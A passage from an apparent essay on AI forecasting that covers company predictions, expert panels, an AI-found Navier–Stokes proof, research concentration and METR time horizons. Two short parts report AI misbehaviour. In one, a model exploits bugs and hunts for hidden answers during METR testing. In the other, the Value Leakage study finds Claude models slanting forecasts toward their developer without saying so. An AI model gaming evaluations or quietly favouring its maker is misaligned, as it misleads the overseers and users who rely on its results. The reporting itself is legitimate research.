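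Murphy and colleagues also analysed the panelists' written reasons. Panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's remark and treated it as strong, concrete evidence. Those with low forecasts generally did not mention it, or dismissed company statements. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious.

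The two groups also disagreed about paradigms. Most high forecasters thought modest improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and human collaborators. Low forecasters often argued that LLMs could not do this kind of work at all. Several panelists said it would take "entirely new architectures", and some suggested neurosymbolic systems.

DeepMind's project was poor evidence about LLMs because it used a different kind of AI. Brown University's *From the Lab* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who worked with DeepMind, searched for blowups in simpler equations using physics-informed neural networks, which have known physical laws built in. In September 2025, his team reported signs of a blowup in a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder.

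The team had made the computation manageable by assuming that the fluid spins symmetrically around a central axis. In February 2026 three mathematicians showed that almost any frictionless blowup with this symmetry would disappear once friction was added back. "The method, as it stands, does not work," the mathematician Frank Merle said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*. Hassabis's deadline passed in July. On 26 August Brown University reported that Gómez-Serrano did not expect a definitive answer soon, and that proving any candidate blowup correct could take years.

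Thirteen days later, OpenAI published a solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found it, running on a model the public could not use. The agents worked for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to write the proof in Lean and check it. OpenAI executives said the work cost millions of dollars.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account from OpenAI that is a small example of how expectations can produce results. On 1 September the company heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, so it set its new model to work on all the open ones. The rumours were probably exaggerated. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had proved in August that the Euler equations can blow up. These are the Navier–Stokes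 equations without friction, and they are not on the prize list. If their proof was the source of the rumours, OpenAI spent millions of dollars because of an exaggerated story, and the work produced a real solution.

Buckmaster gives a less flattering account in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. He says OpenAI already had a team on the problem, and that after hearing about the method he and Alpöge were using, this team turned to it. The method, called forcing, builds a blowup with the outside force *f*, a term most experts leave out of the equations. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had devised the method over the previous few years. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

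The official problem allows an outside force *f*, but some mathematicians could have called its use a loophole. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge removed that objection in November with a proof that uses no outside force and was also heavily assisted by AI.

### Who was right to trust DeepMind?

The panelists who trusted Hassabis made the better forecast. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem more than a year before LEAP's first deadline, and the median expert had thought a solution by that deadline only 10 percent likely. But DeepMind did not deliver what Hassabis had suggested, so those who dismissed his remark were right about its project even though they underestimated AI. OpenAI solved the problem 20 months after the remark with a different method, which the remark gave no reason to expect.

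One event does not refute even a 10 percent forecast, since things with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Some forecasts were also low for a reason that had little to do with AI. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and any award, and many forecasters who gave low probabilities thought this made the early dates almost impossible.

The argument that LLMs were the wrong kind of system held up less well. OpenAI's model, which Scientific American describes as an LLM, solved the problem without the new architecture that sceptics had thought necessary. A sceptic could reply that the creative step was forcing, which came from people. That is a fair point about who had the idea, but many forecasters who gave low probabilities had also doubted that LLMs could turn such an idea into a proof.

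Outsiders can check only some of the claims in this episode. They don't have to trust OpenAI about the theorem, because the proof checker Lean has verified every step. But Lean cannot verify how the agents came to use forcing, or whether OpenAI had trained the model on other people's unpublished work, and outsiders would need to know both to judge how much an LLM can invent for itself. Buckmaster says he asked about training and did not get an answer.

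### What a company loses by being wrong

A claim is better evidence when a false one would be expensive. The table ranks four kinds of claim from cheapest to most expensive:

| Kind of claim | Example | If it turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Hassabis on a Millennium Prize problem, January 2025 | an embarrassing quotation, if anyone remembers it |
| Launch post | OpenAI on o3's FrontierMath score, December 2024 | testers may find out when the product is released |
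| Dated target | Anthropic to the US government on AI by 2027, March 2025 | everyone can see the miss on a known date |
| Securities filing | Anthropic's amended filing, November 2026 | investors may sue |

The ranking is rough. A launch post can be more informative than a target with a date if customers can test the product that day, and a company may lose very little by missing a date if its competitors miss theirs too.

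Anthropic's filing illustrates how legal risk can lead a company to qualify its claims. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which is met if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. A company leader might easily have left out that last qualification in an interview. METR, which had access to internal data, had already estimated that Anthropic's progress was speeding up, so the statement did not depend on the company's word alone.

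Filings can't be taken at face value either, though. Lawyers want companies to disclose anything that might go wrong, so filings may emphasize unlikely dangers. A warning that a product will be extremely powerful can also serve as an advertisement.

Some predictions by company leaders have already come due or soon will. Here is Hassabis's remark beside two predictions from a list that Murphy and colleagues compared with the panel's forecasts:

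| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | missed |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2025 | a Millennium Prize problem solved within a year and a half | DeepMind missed it; OpenAI solved one about two months late |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | undecided |

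Musk's prediction failed on any ordinary reading. In October 2025 the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, all of which people had completed. Amodei's prediction still has a year left. It was about almost all things, so being extraordinarily good at mathematics, as AI now is, will not be enough. AI's best score on the same freelance projects is now 41.3 percent, and robots remain clumsy at housework.

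Amodei also predicted that AI would do 90 percent of coding within six months. One LEAP expert called this prediction "a fantastic dud" in 2025. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the prediction was too early and too broad but right about the direction of change. The same is true of Hassabis's remark. These statements were fairly useful as signs of rapid progress but unreliable for planning around specific dates.

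These examples can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Murphy and colleagues chose Musk's and Amodei's predictions to show how far company leaders differed from the panel, and because people repeat bold predictions more often than cautious ones. It makes more sense to track each speaker's record, as some panelists evidently did. One wrote that Musk had been talking about self-driving cars for ages and that the results had always been worse than he said.

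The predictions are also mostly about when AI will reach some level, and they don't specify how. Someone who believed Amodei's date would still have to decide whether an LLM would reach that level by then.

### Does publicity change beliefs?

It is hard to show that company claims changed anyone's mind. LEAP forecasters who gave high forecasts cited the DeepMind remark, but they may already have been optimistic and looked for a reason to give. Those who gave low forecasts may have ignored the remark because it did not fit what they thought.

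Repeated surveys of the same people help a little. LEAP asked its members in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. They used a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had taken part both times:

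| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The averages rose during nine months of heavy publicity, but AI also improved a great deal in those months, so the effect of the claims can't be separated from that of the progress. Members of the public changed their answers the least, though one might expect them to change the most if publicity alone were responsible, because they have fewer other sources of information.

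An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could show a statement like Hassabis's to a random half of a group of forecasters and compare their answers with those of the other half. They could also vary the speaker to test whether people give more weight to a company leader than to an academic making the same claim. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on language models instead of people. In one test, a user shares a tweet in which Marcus argues that LLMs are not the way to reach AGI, and asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI with LLMs. The tweet tags one of six companies: Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI. The tag should not affect the answer, because the question is about all companies. The researchers asked each model many times, using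 three wordings of the question, and compared its probabilities when the tweet tagged its own developer with its probabilities when the tweet tagged another company.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave LLMs a better chance of reaching AGI when the tweet tagged Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave LLMs a slightly lower chance when the tweet tagged Google. The models' displayed reasoning mostly did not mention any bias or conflict of interest.

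The researchers found the same pattern when a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked whether the AI bubble would burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic. This result is harder to interpret, because the question could reasonably be read as partly about that company's prospects. That reading is much less plausible in the tweet test.

Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals, and many of the biases they found were small. The tests also do not show which estimate is closest to the truth. But anyone who asks a chatbot whether LLMs will reach AGI is using a product from a company with a stake in the answer, and at least some chatbots change their answer when a company's name appears. Asking several companies'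 models, without naming any company, is an easy precaution, but it would not remove a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for LLMs over other paradigms.

### The public expects slower progress than experts

In LEAP's results, the public mostly expects slower AI progress than experts do, which is the opposite of what we would see if hype mostly influenced people who know little about AI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

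The public expected AI to manage three-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of 2026, only slightly less than the experts' 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, passing the public's year-end forecast three days before the survey closed.

The same difference appeared in LEAP's earlier surveys. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71 percent of them and more in 21 percent, and the rest showed no significant difference. The median expert thought AI would solve 75 percent of FrontierMath's problems by 2030, while the median member of the public said 50 percent. Careless answers do not seem to explain this, since the answers of people who had forecast accurately in other studies did not differ systematically from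 those of people who had forecast badly.

There are exceptions. The public expected more than experts from AI-discovered drugs by 2027, but less by 2040. This is consistent with publicity making a technology seem closer than it is without persuading people that it will go very far. The public also put slightly more weight than experts on a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 (26 percent against 23 percent), though that question asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario.

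This doesn't rule out an effect of hype on the public, who might have expected even less without it. Experts also hear more company claims than most people do, and some of them work for the companies, so they can't serve as a comparison group that hype hasn't reached. Experts may expect more because they use the newest models, because they hear more promises, or both.

The public is also less hopeful about what AI will do for society. In LEAP's 2026 survey, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. The Pew Research Center found a much wider gap in 2024, when 56 percent of AI experts and only 17 percent of American adults expected a positive effect. The two polls used different samples and methods, so the difference between 17 and 42 percent does not show that the public has become more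 positive about AI. But both suggest that company promises have not won the public over. People who distrust AI companies may discount their forecasts as well as their promises, in which case more publicity could even lower their expectations.

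## How do money, hardware and imitation strengthen a leading paradigm?

Results attract investment just as company promises do, so a paradigm that gets ahead can pull further ahead, even if it is no better than its rivals:

1. A method produces a striking result, as deep learning did at ImageNet in 2012.
2. Investors and research agencies put more money into it.
3. The money buys chips and data and pays researchers, who write software that makes the method easier to use.
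4. With more people and computing power, the method produces more results, which attract more money.

Funding can turn a small, lucky lead into a very large one. Suppose two paradigms are equally good, so each produces results in proportion to its funding, and by luck one produces 55 percent of the first year's results. If funders divide the next year's money in the same proportions, the split stays at 55 to 45. If they favour the leader more heavily, dividing the money in proportion to the square of each paradigm's results, the leader's share grows to 60 percent in the second year, 69 in the third, 83 in the fourth and 96 in the fifth. Someone who first looked at the field in the fifth year would see one paradigm producing nearly all the results, even though the two were equally good.

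Money helps some methods more than others. Japan's Fifth Generation project was well funded but missed its larger aims. A long-lasting lead is therefore good evidence that a method can turn money into results, but much weaker evidence about what a rival would have done with the same money, because nobody has tried funding a rival at that level.

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) compares AI with older technologies that became hard to replace, such as the petrol engine and the QWERTY keyboard. Early luck can greatly affect which design wins. The military was the first large customer for nuclear reactors, and the industry became committed to a design that met military needs but suited civilian power stations less well. A design also becomes more useful as more people learn it and make things that work with it. Someone starting a deep learning project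 today can use free software that Google and Meta originally developed and hire people who already know it, while someone with a completely new paradigm may have to write the software and train the staff first.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks.

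Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. An ordinary computer's main processor, the CPU, can carry out almost any instruction, but it works more or less in sequence and loses time fetching data from memory. A graphics chip, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games and film graphics, but the chips are also excellent at multiplying matrices, because each number in the answer can be calculated separately. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

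Software had favoured symbolic AI in a similar way. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master Lisp or Prolog, programming languages that work well for logic but are awkward for neural networks. Several special-purpose computers of the 1980s, including the Fifth Generation's, were also built for logic programs. The popularity of symbolic AI attracted funding for tools that made its main rival harder to pursue. The chips that neural networks needed came from a market unrelated to AI.

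Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Chips also can't explain the whole delay, since neural networks lacked large labelled datasets until ImageNet. A method's luck with chips is weak evidence that it is the best idea in principle, but it is a good reason to expect that method to reach AGI first, because its rivals may have to wait years for suitable hardware.

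The wait can be long because developing a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years when Hooker wrote. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that already have paying users. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a computer vision design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other chips optimised for matrix multiplication, which made it more expensive to find out whether they were a better idea.

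*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same argument to LLMs. If engineers design chips around the transformer, they may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, and recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips still in development, which would give manufacturers a reason to make those chips.

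According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022, and Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, supplies over 60 percent of that capacity. LLMs and world models can both use these chips, but a symbolic system that mostly follows long chains of rules gains much less from them.

### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tested whether the success of deep learning had reduced the variety of AI research. They collected papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020, used software to sort their contents into several hundred topics, and measured diversity in three ways: how evenly the papers were spread over the topics, how different the topics were from each other, and a combination of the two.

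The first two measures rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. So the early deep learning boom came with more variety, which later stagnated, with a decline in only some of the checks. However, variety of topics is an imperfect measure of variety of paradigms, because papers on translation and on medical scans add to it even if both use the same kind of neural network. The researchers also found that topics associated with symbolic methods made up a shrinking share of the total, which is closer to a measure of how paradigms were faring.

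Papers with company authors were less varied than the rest on all three measures. Klinger and colleagues found that companies concentrated on deep learning and the computing it requires, while universities did relatively more on health, ethics and other AI methods. But profit is probably not the only cause of narrowness, since MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the least varied institutions, along with Google and Microsoft. The estimates for single institutions are very uncertain, though.

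Companies had meanwhile become much more important in the field. *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, by Eastwood, summarises a 2023 *Science* article in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this change. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs were taking jobs in industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier. Companies produced 96 percent of the largest models, and their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Ahmed worried that benchmarks set by industry would lead young academics to follow industry "instead of thinking about things differently".

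Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one on their own, and the rest were collaborations or came from other organisations. Universities still publish far more research, writing 68 percent of AI papers in 2024 compared with 11.5 percent for companies. Companies also wrote fewer of the 100 most-cited papers, down from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. But a university group with a new paradigm could rarely build a system large enough to compare with the leading LLMs.

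Research shifted rapidly towards LLMs after Klinger's data end. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the papers at five leading conferences that had "language model" among their keywords. There were fewer than 340 a year up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or about 19 percent of that year's papers. This count probably misses papers that use an LLM without making it their subject. At conferences on language, LLM papers made up more than 60 percent of papers by 2024, according to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025).

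But a paradigm can lose much of its share of a fast-growing field and still have more people working on it than ever. The five conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, so even without the language model papers there were more than six times as many as in 2017. Reinforcement learning, for example, kept growing steadily while LLMs overtook it.

### When researchers copy each other

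Researchers also look at what their colleagues work on. This is sensible, because colleagues may know something they don't, but it can mislead a whole group. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and stop using their own evidence. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a well-known model of cascades in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of research on them.

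Suppose researchers choose one at a time between paradigms A and B, which look equally promising at the start, though A is better. Each researcher has private evidence that points to the better paradigm 60 percent of the time. She can also see what earlier researchers chose, but not their evidence. If the evidence for A and B is equally strong, she tosses a coin.

- The first researcher follows her own evidence.
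- The second does the same if her evidence agrees with the first choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and she tosses a coin.
- If the first two chose the same paradigm, the third should copy them whatever her own evidence says. Her evidence can cancel out the first researcher's, but the second choice still counts slightly in that paradigm's favour.
- The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have made the same choice anyway, so she copies too, and so does everyone after her.
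- If the first two chose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third starts afresh.

The chance that the first two both choose A is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48. The chance that they both choose B is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the process starts again with the next pair. The group therefore settles on B, the wrong paradigm, with probability 0.28/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 37 percent.

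A single researcher would be wrong 40 percent of the time, and a group of thousands does hardly better, because the cascade stops people from revealing their private evidence. If just 101 researchers had voted on that evidence without seeing each other's choices, the majority would have been wrong only about 2 percent of the time.

Cascades are fragile because, however many people have joined one, their choices reflect the evidence of only the first few. In this example, a public test result that is twice as likely if B is better would be enough to make researchers use their own evidence again. People also copy less than the model assumes. In laboratory experiments where 40 people chose in turn, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 sequences.

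AI research also differs from the model in ways that should make lasting mistakes rarer. Researchers see results as well as each other's choices, so they would notice if a popular paradigm kept failing. They can read each other's arguments and change direction later. The 37 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the field is wrong about LLMs.

Most results come from the paradigm that most researchers work on. If hardly anyone works on a rival paradigm, it will produce few results that could show it is better. Neural networks were in roughly this position in the 1970s. Researchers can also copy a consensus that does not exist. Language researchers may have done this in 2022, when they greatly overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling.

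### The experts change too

A growing paradigm also changes who counts as an expert. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 30 percent of them expect LLMs to reach AGI. Then 2,000 people join, many of them attracted by LLMs, and 60 percent of them expect the same. In a new survey, 1,500 of the 3,000 researchers, or 50 percent, would expect LLMs to reach AGI, even though nobody had changed their mind.

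AI has grown fast enough for this to matter, although an eightfold increase in papers doesn't mean eight times as many researchers. The growth has also been uneven. Stanford HAI reports that NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had 26,380 attendees in 2025, while a conference on knowledge representation, a traditional home of symbolic AI, had about 180. A survey that sampled the two conferences in proportion to attendance would include about 147 people from NeurIPS for each one from the smaller conference.

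People also move between fields. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracks where active language researchers publish. Until 2020, about 80 percent of their papers appeared at the field's own venues. By 2025 that share fell to 63 percent, while the share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4 to 31 percent. The 2022 survey of language researchers drew on the field's own venues, so repeating it now would miss more of those who have moved. If they are keener on LLMs than those who stayed, the survey would understate support for LLMs.

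Others leave a paradigm because they lose faith in it. The Associated Press's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end. One example can't show how common such departures are. But if enough doubters leave, those who remain will look more united, again without anyone having been persuaded.

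Newcomers may have joined because they saw good evidence, and they may be right. But if the same few results convinced all of them, 2,000 newcomers do not add 2,000 independent judgements. Surveys could ask when respondents entered the field and report long-standing members' answers separately. Panels that survey the same people repeatedly, such as LEAP, avoid much of this problem.

### Is it better to spread out or concentrate?

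Even if every researcher agrees on which paradigm is most promising, the field may do better if some of them work on another. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Each extra researcher usually adds less to a method's chance of success than the one before, so at some point the next person would be more useful on a rival method. Kitcher also argued that ambition can help spread researchers across methods, because a scientist who wants credit may prefer a method with fewer people to share the credit with.

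Whether this works depends on how much the leading method loses. Suppose 100 researchers can work on A or B, and the two methods succeed or fail independently:

| Division of researchers | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 on A | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 80 on A, 20 on B; A loses little | 55% | 20% | 64% |
| 80 on A, 20 on B; A loses a lot | 40% | 20% | 52% |

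In the second row, spreading out is better even though A is still far more promising than B. In the third, concentrating is better because A has a good chance only if nearly everyone works on it.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, simulated scientists who repeatedly chose between two methods and shared their results. Groups in which each scientist heard from only a few others were more likely to settle on the better method than groups in which everyone heard everything, though they took longer. When everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can make all the scientists abandon the better method at once. AI researchers are close to that situation, since they post most of their papers online as soon as they finish them.

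Researchers might not explore enough alternatives if left to themselves. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu in which society would benefit from keeping a second-best technology alive, but each researcher does better by working on the dominant one. If the dominant technology later runs into trouble, everybody gains from having an alternative, but the person who maintained it receives little of that gain. Alternatives can also be useful as parts of a combined system, as in AlphaGo, which used neural networks together with tree search, a much older technique for looking ahead in games.

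The case for concentration is strongest where a method works only at a large scale. Thompson told Eastwood that AI, unlike drug research, is hard to break into separate modules, because companies have to build new features for ChatGPT on top of the whole existing model. A hundred laboratories with a hundredth of the computing power each could not have trained today's leading LLMs. Concentration is also less risky if it is reversible, and Alexander's argument that laboratories could quickly move their chips to a better paradigm suggests that it partly is. But expertise is harder to move than chips, and deep learning could take off in 2012 partly because a few groups had kept working on neural networks while they were unpopular.

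These arguments are compatible with giving most of the computing power to the leading paradigm while small groups continue work on several others. Small groups take little computing power from the leader, which makes the second row of the table more likely than the third. However, they would not be enough to develop a rival that also works only at a large scale.

### Money for other routes

Some rivals have recently attracted large sums. LeCun started AMI Labs after about 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, and Tech Times calls it one of the best-funded bets against the prevailing view of AI. In June 2026, Odyssey ML, which develops models that simulate the physical world, raised €267 million from investors including Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD (*Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, The Irish Times, 2026).

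These are small amounts by the standards of the industry. Quartz reports the AI Index's latest figure for private AI investment in the United States, $285.9 billion, and AMI's roughly one billion dollars is about 0.4 percent of that. The comparison is rough because the total includes many companies that don't train LLMs. But the supporters of neural networks had far less than a billion dollars in 2000, so LeCun's new approach will get a much fairer test than his old one did then.

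Investors can back world models without betting against LLMs. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to companies developing either technology and benefit if either group needs more chips. Investors may also want better robots or simulations and have no view on AGI. Because world models are usually neural networks too, this money does little to spread effort beyond deep learning.

Researchers' own interest may be a further sign. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for patterns in publication numbers that tend to come before a topic suddenly takes off, and used their 2025 data to flag world models as a topic to watch in 2026–2028. When they tested the method on earlier years, only 27 percent of the topics they flagged took off, though that was twice the 13.5 percent rate for all topics. Their list for 2026–2028 also includes several extensions of LLMs, such as agents and reasoning.

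### When money and forecasts disagree

In November 2026, two signs of momentum moved in opposite directions. On 5 November, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell 4.4 percent, and the Nasdaq, which contains many technology companies, entered a correction, usually a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip companies dropped by as much as 11.2 percent during the day, and Nvidia by 9 percent, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). That month, Patel and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced that they expected very powerful AI much sooner than they had previously.

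Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, and they worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. They could have had all these concerns even if LLMs were still improving. Share prices depend on expected profits, and competition or the cost of chips could leave AI developers with little profit while AI improves very quickly. The fall in share prices was also poor evidence about which paradigm will reach AGI, since Nvidia's customers include companies that train other kinds of neural network.

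A lasting fall could still affect the technology, because progress depends partly on money. Analysts at the bank UBS estimate that pauses in construction could threaten around 30 percent of the data centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028, Reuters reports. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, also rose to a record, a sign that lenders saw a greater risk of default. If companies can't borrow cheaply or build on time, LLMs will get less additional computing power than forecasters have assumed. A paradigm that needs less computing power could then compete more easily with LLMs, provided that nervous investors were still willing to fund it.

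## Why did expert forecasts swing in 2025 and 2026?

In the two years before the forecasts of November 2026, the expected arrival of AGI moved closer, then further away, then closer again. The first shift began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In January 2025, a few weeks after o3's high score on ARC-AGI, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" in two or three. Rob Wiblin collects these statements in an essay for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recorded in January 2026, and tries to explain why the enthusiasm then faded.

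*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of that spring, was a month-by-month story of how AI might take over AI research during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year and their medians were later, but many readers took 2027 as the date they expected. A median can fall well after the most likely year because the chance that something happens later is spread over many years. The group added a note about this in November 2025, seven months after the story came out.

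Wiblin reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031 at the start of 2025 and in November 2033 about a year later. The expected wait therefore grew from six and a half years to nearly eight. The Metaculus question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so the date depends on more than progress in LLMs. Since anyone can join or leave the site, some of the shift may come from different people answering.

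### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the argument in both years was about one graph. METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), published that March. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

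odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*b*

When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 percent chance of success, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as *t* increases. METR also reads an 80 percent horizon from the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, which is always much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two numbers imply that *b* is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 would succeed at a four-and-a-half-hour task about 36 percent of the time.

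A horizon of two hours doesn't mean the AI works for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour job. Horizons also become hard to measure as models improve, because few test tasks are long enough to challenge the better models. In January 2026 METR increased the number of test tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 the next month was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

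Equal increases on the graph may not reflect equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the doublings before o3, which had a horizon of 92 minutes, probably required little gain in ability, and later ones represent more progress than the graph suggests.

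Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and looked for hidden answers more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

Despite these problems, the graph became very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". One new data point could therefore move many forecasts at once.

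### Why GPT-5 disappointed people when progress was fast

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly four months after o3. Its horizon was about 1.5 times as long as o3's, which implies a doubling about every 200 days. Forum readers compared this with the curve in *AI 2027*, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One pointed out that the 80 percent horizon on that curve reached four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

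On 20 August Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He calculated that progress had sped up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But he had thought the horizon might reach eight hours by then, through much more reinforcement learning and bigger training runs. He also noticed that o3 alone could account for the faster rate, and that progress since its release had been closer to the historical average.

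Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15 percent. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50 to 45 percent, partly because a fast, fairly steady trend made him more confident that progress would continue. A forecaster who expects very fast progress and sees merely fast progress should lengthen their timeline, so a longer timeline does not necessarily mean that AI has slowed down.

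His reasoning also shows how much depends on the doubling time. He thought that AI research might start to speed up substantially once models could do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, or 400 times GPT-5's 25 minutes, which takes between eight and nine doublings:

| If the horizon doubles every... | then month-long tasks take another... |
|---|---|
| 96 days | 2.3 years |
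| 135 days | 3.2 years |
| 170 days (Greenblatt's forecast) | 4.0 years |
| 210 days | 5.0 years |

A few new models can cut the estimated doubling time from 210 days to 135, which alone brings the forecast date forward by nearly two years.

Wiblin gives several technical reasons for the gloom that followed. Training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, mostly did not make models good at things like booking a flight or organising an event, as many people had hoped it would. Analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that over two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think longer, and companies didn't have enough chips to keep extending that time. Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text, since a model may reason for hundreds of pages and then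 learn only whether its answer was right.

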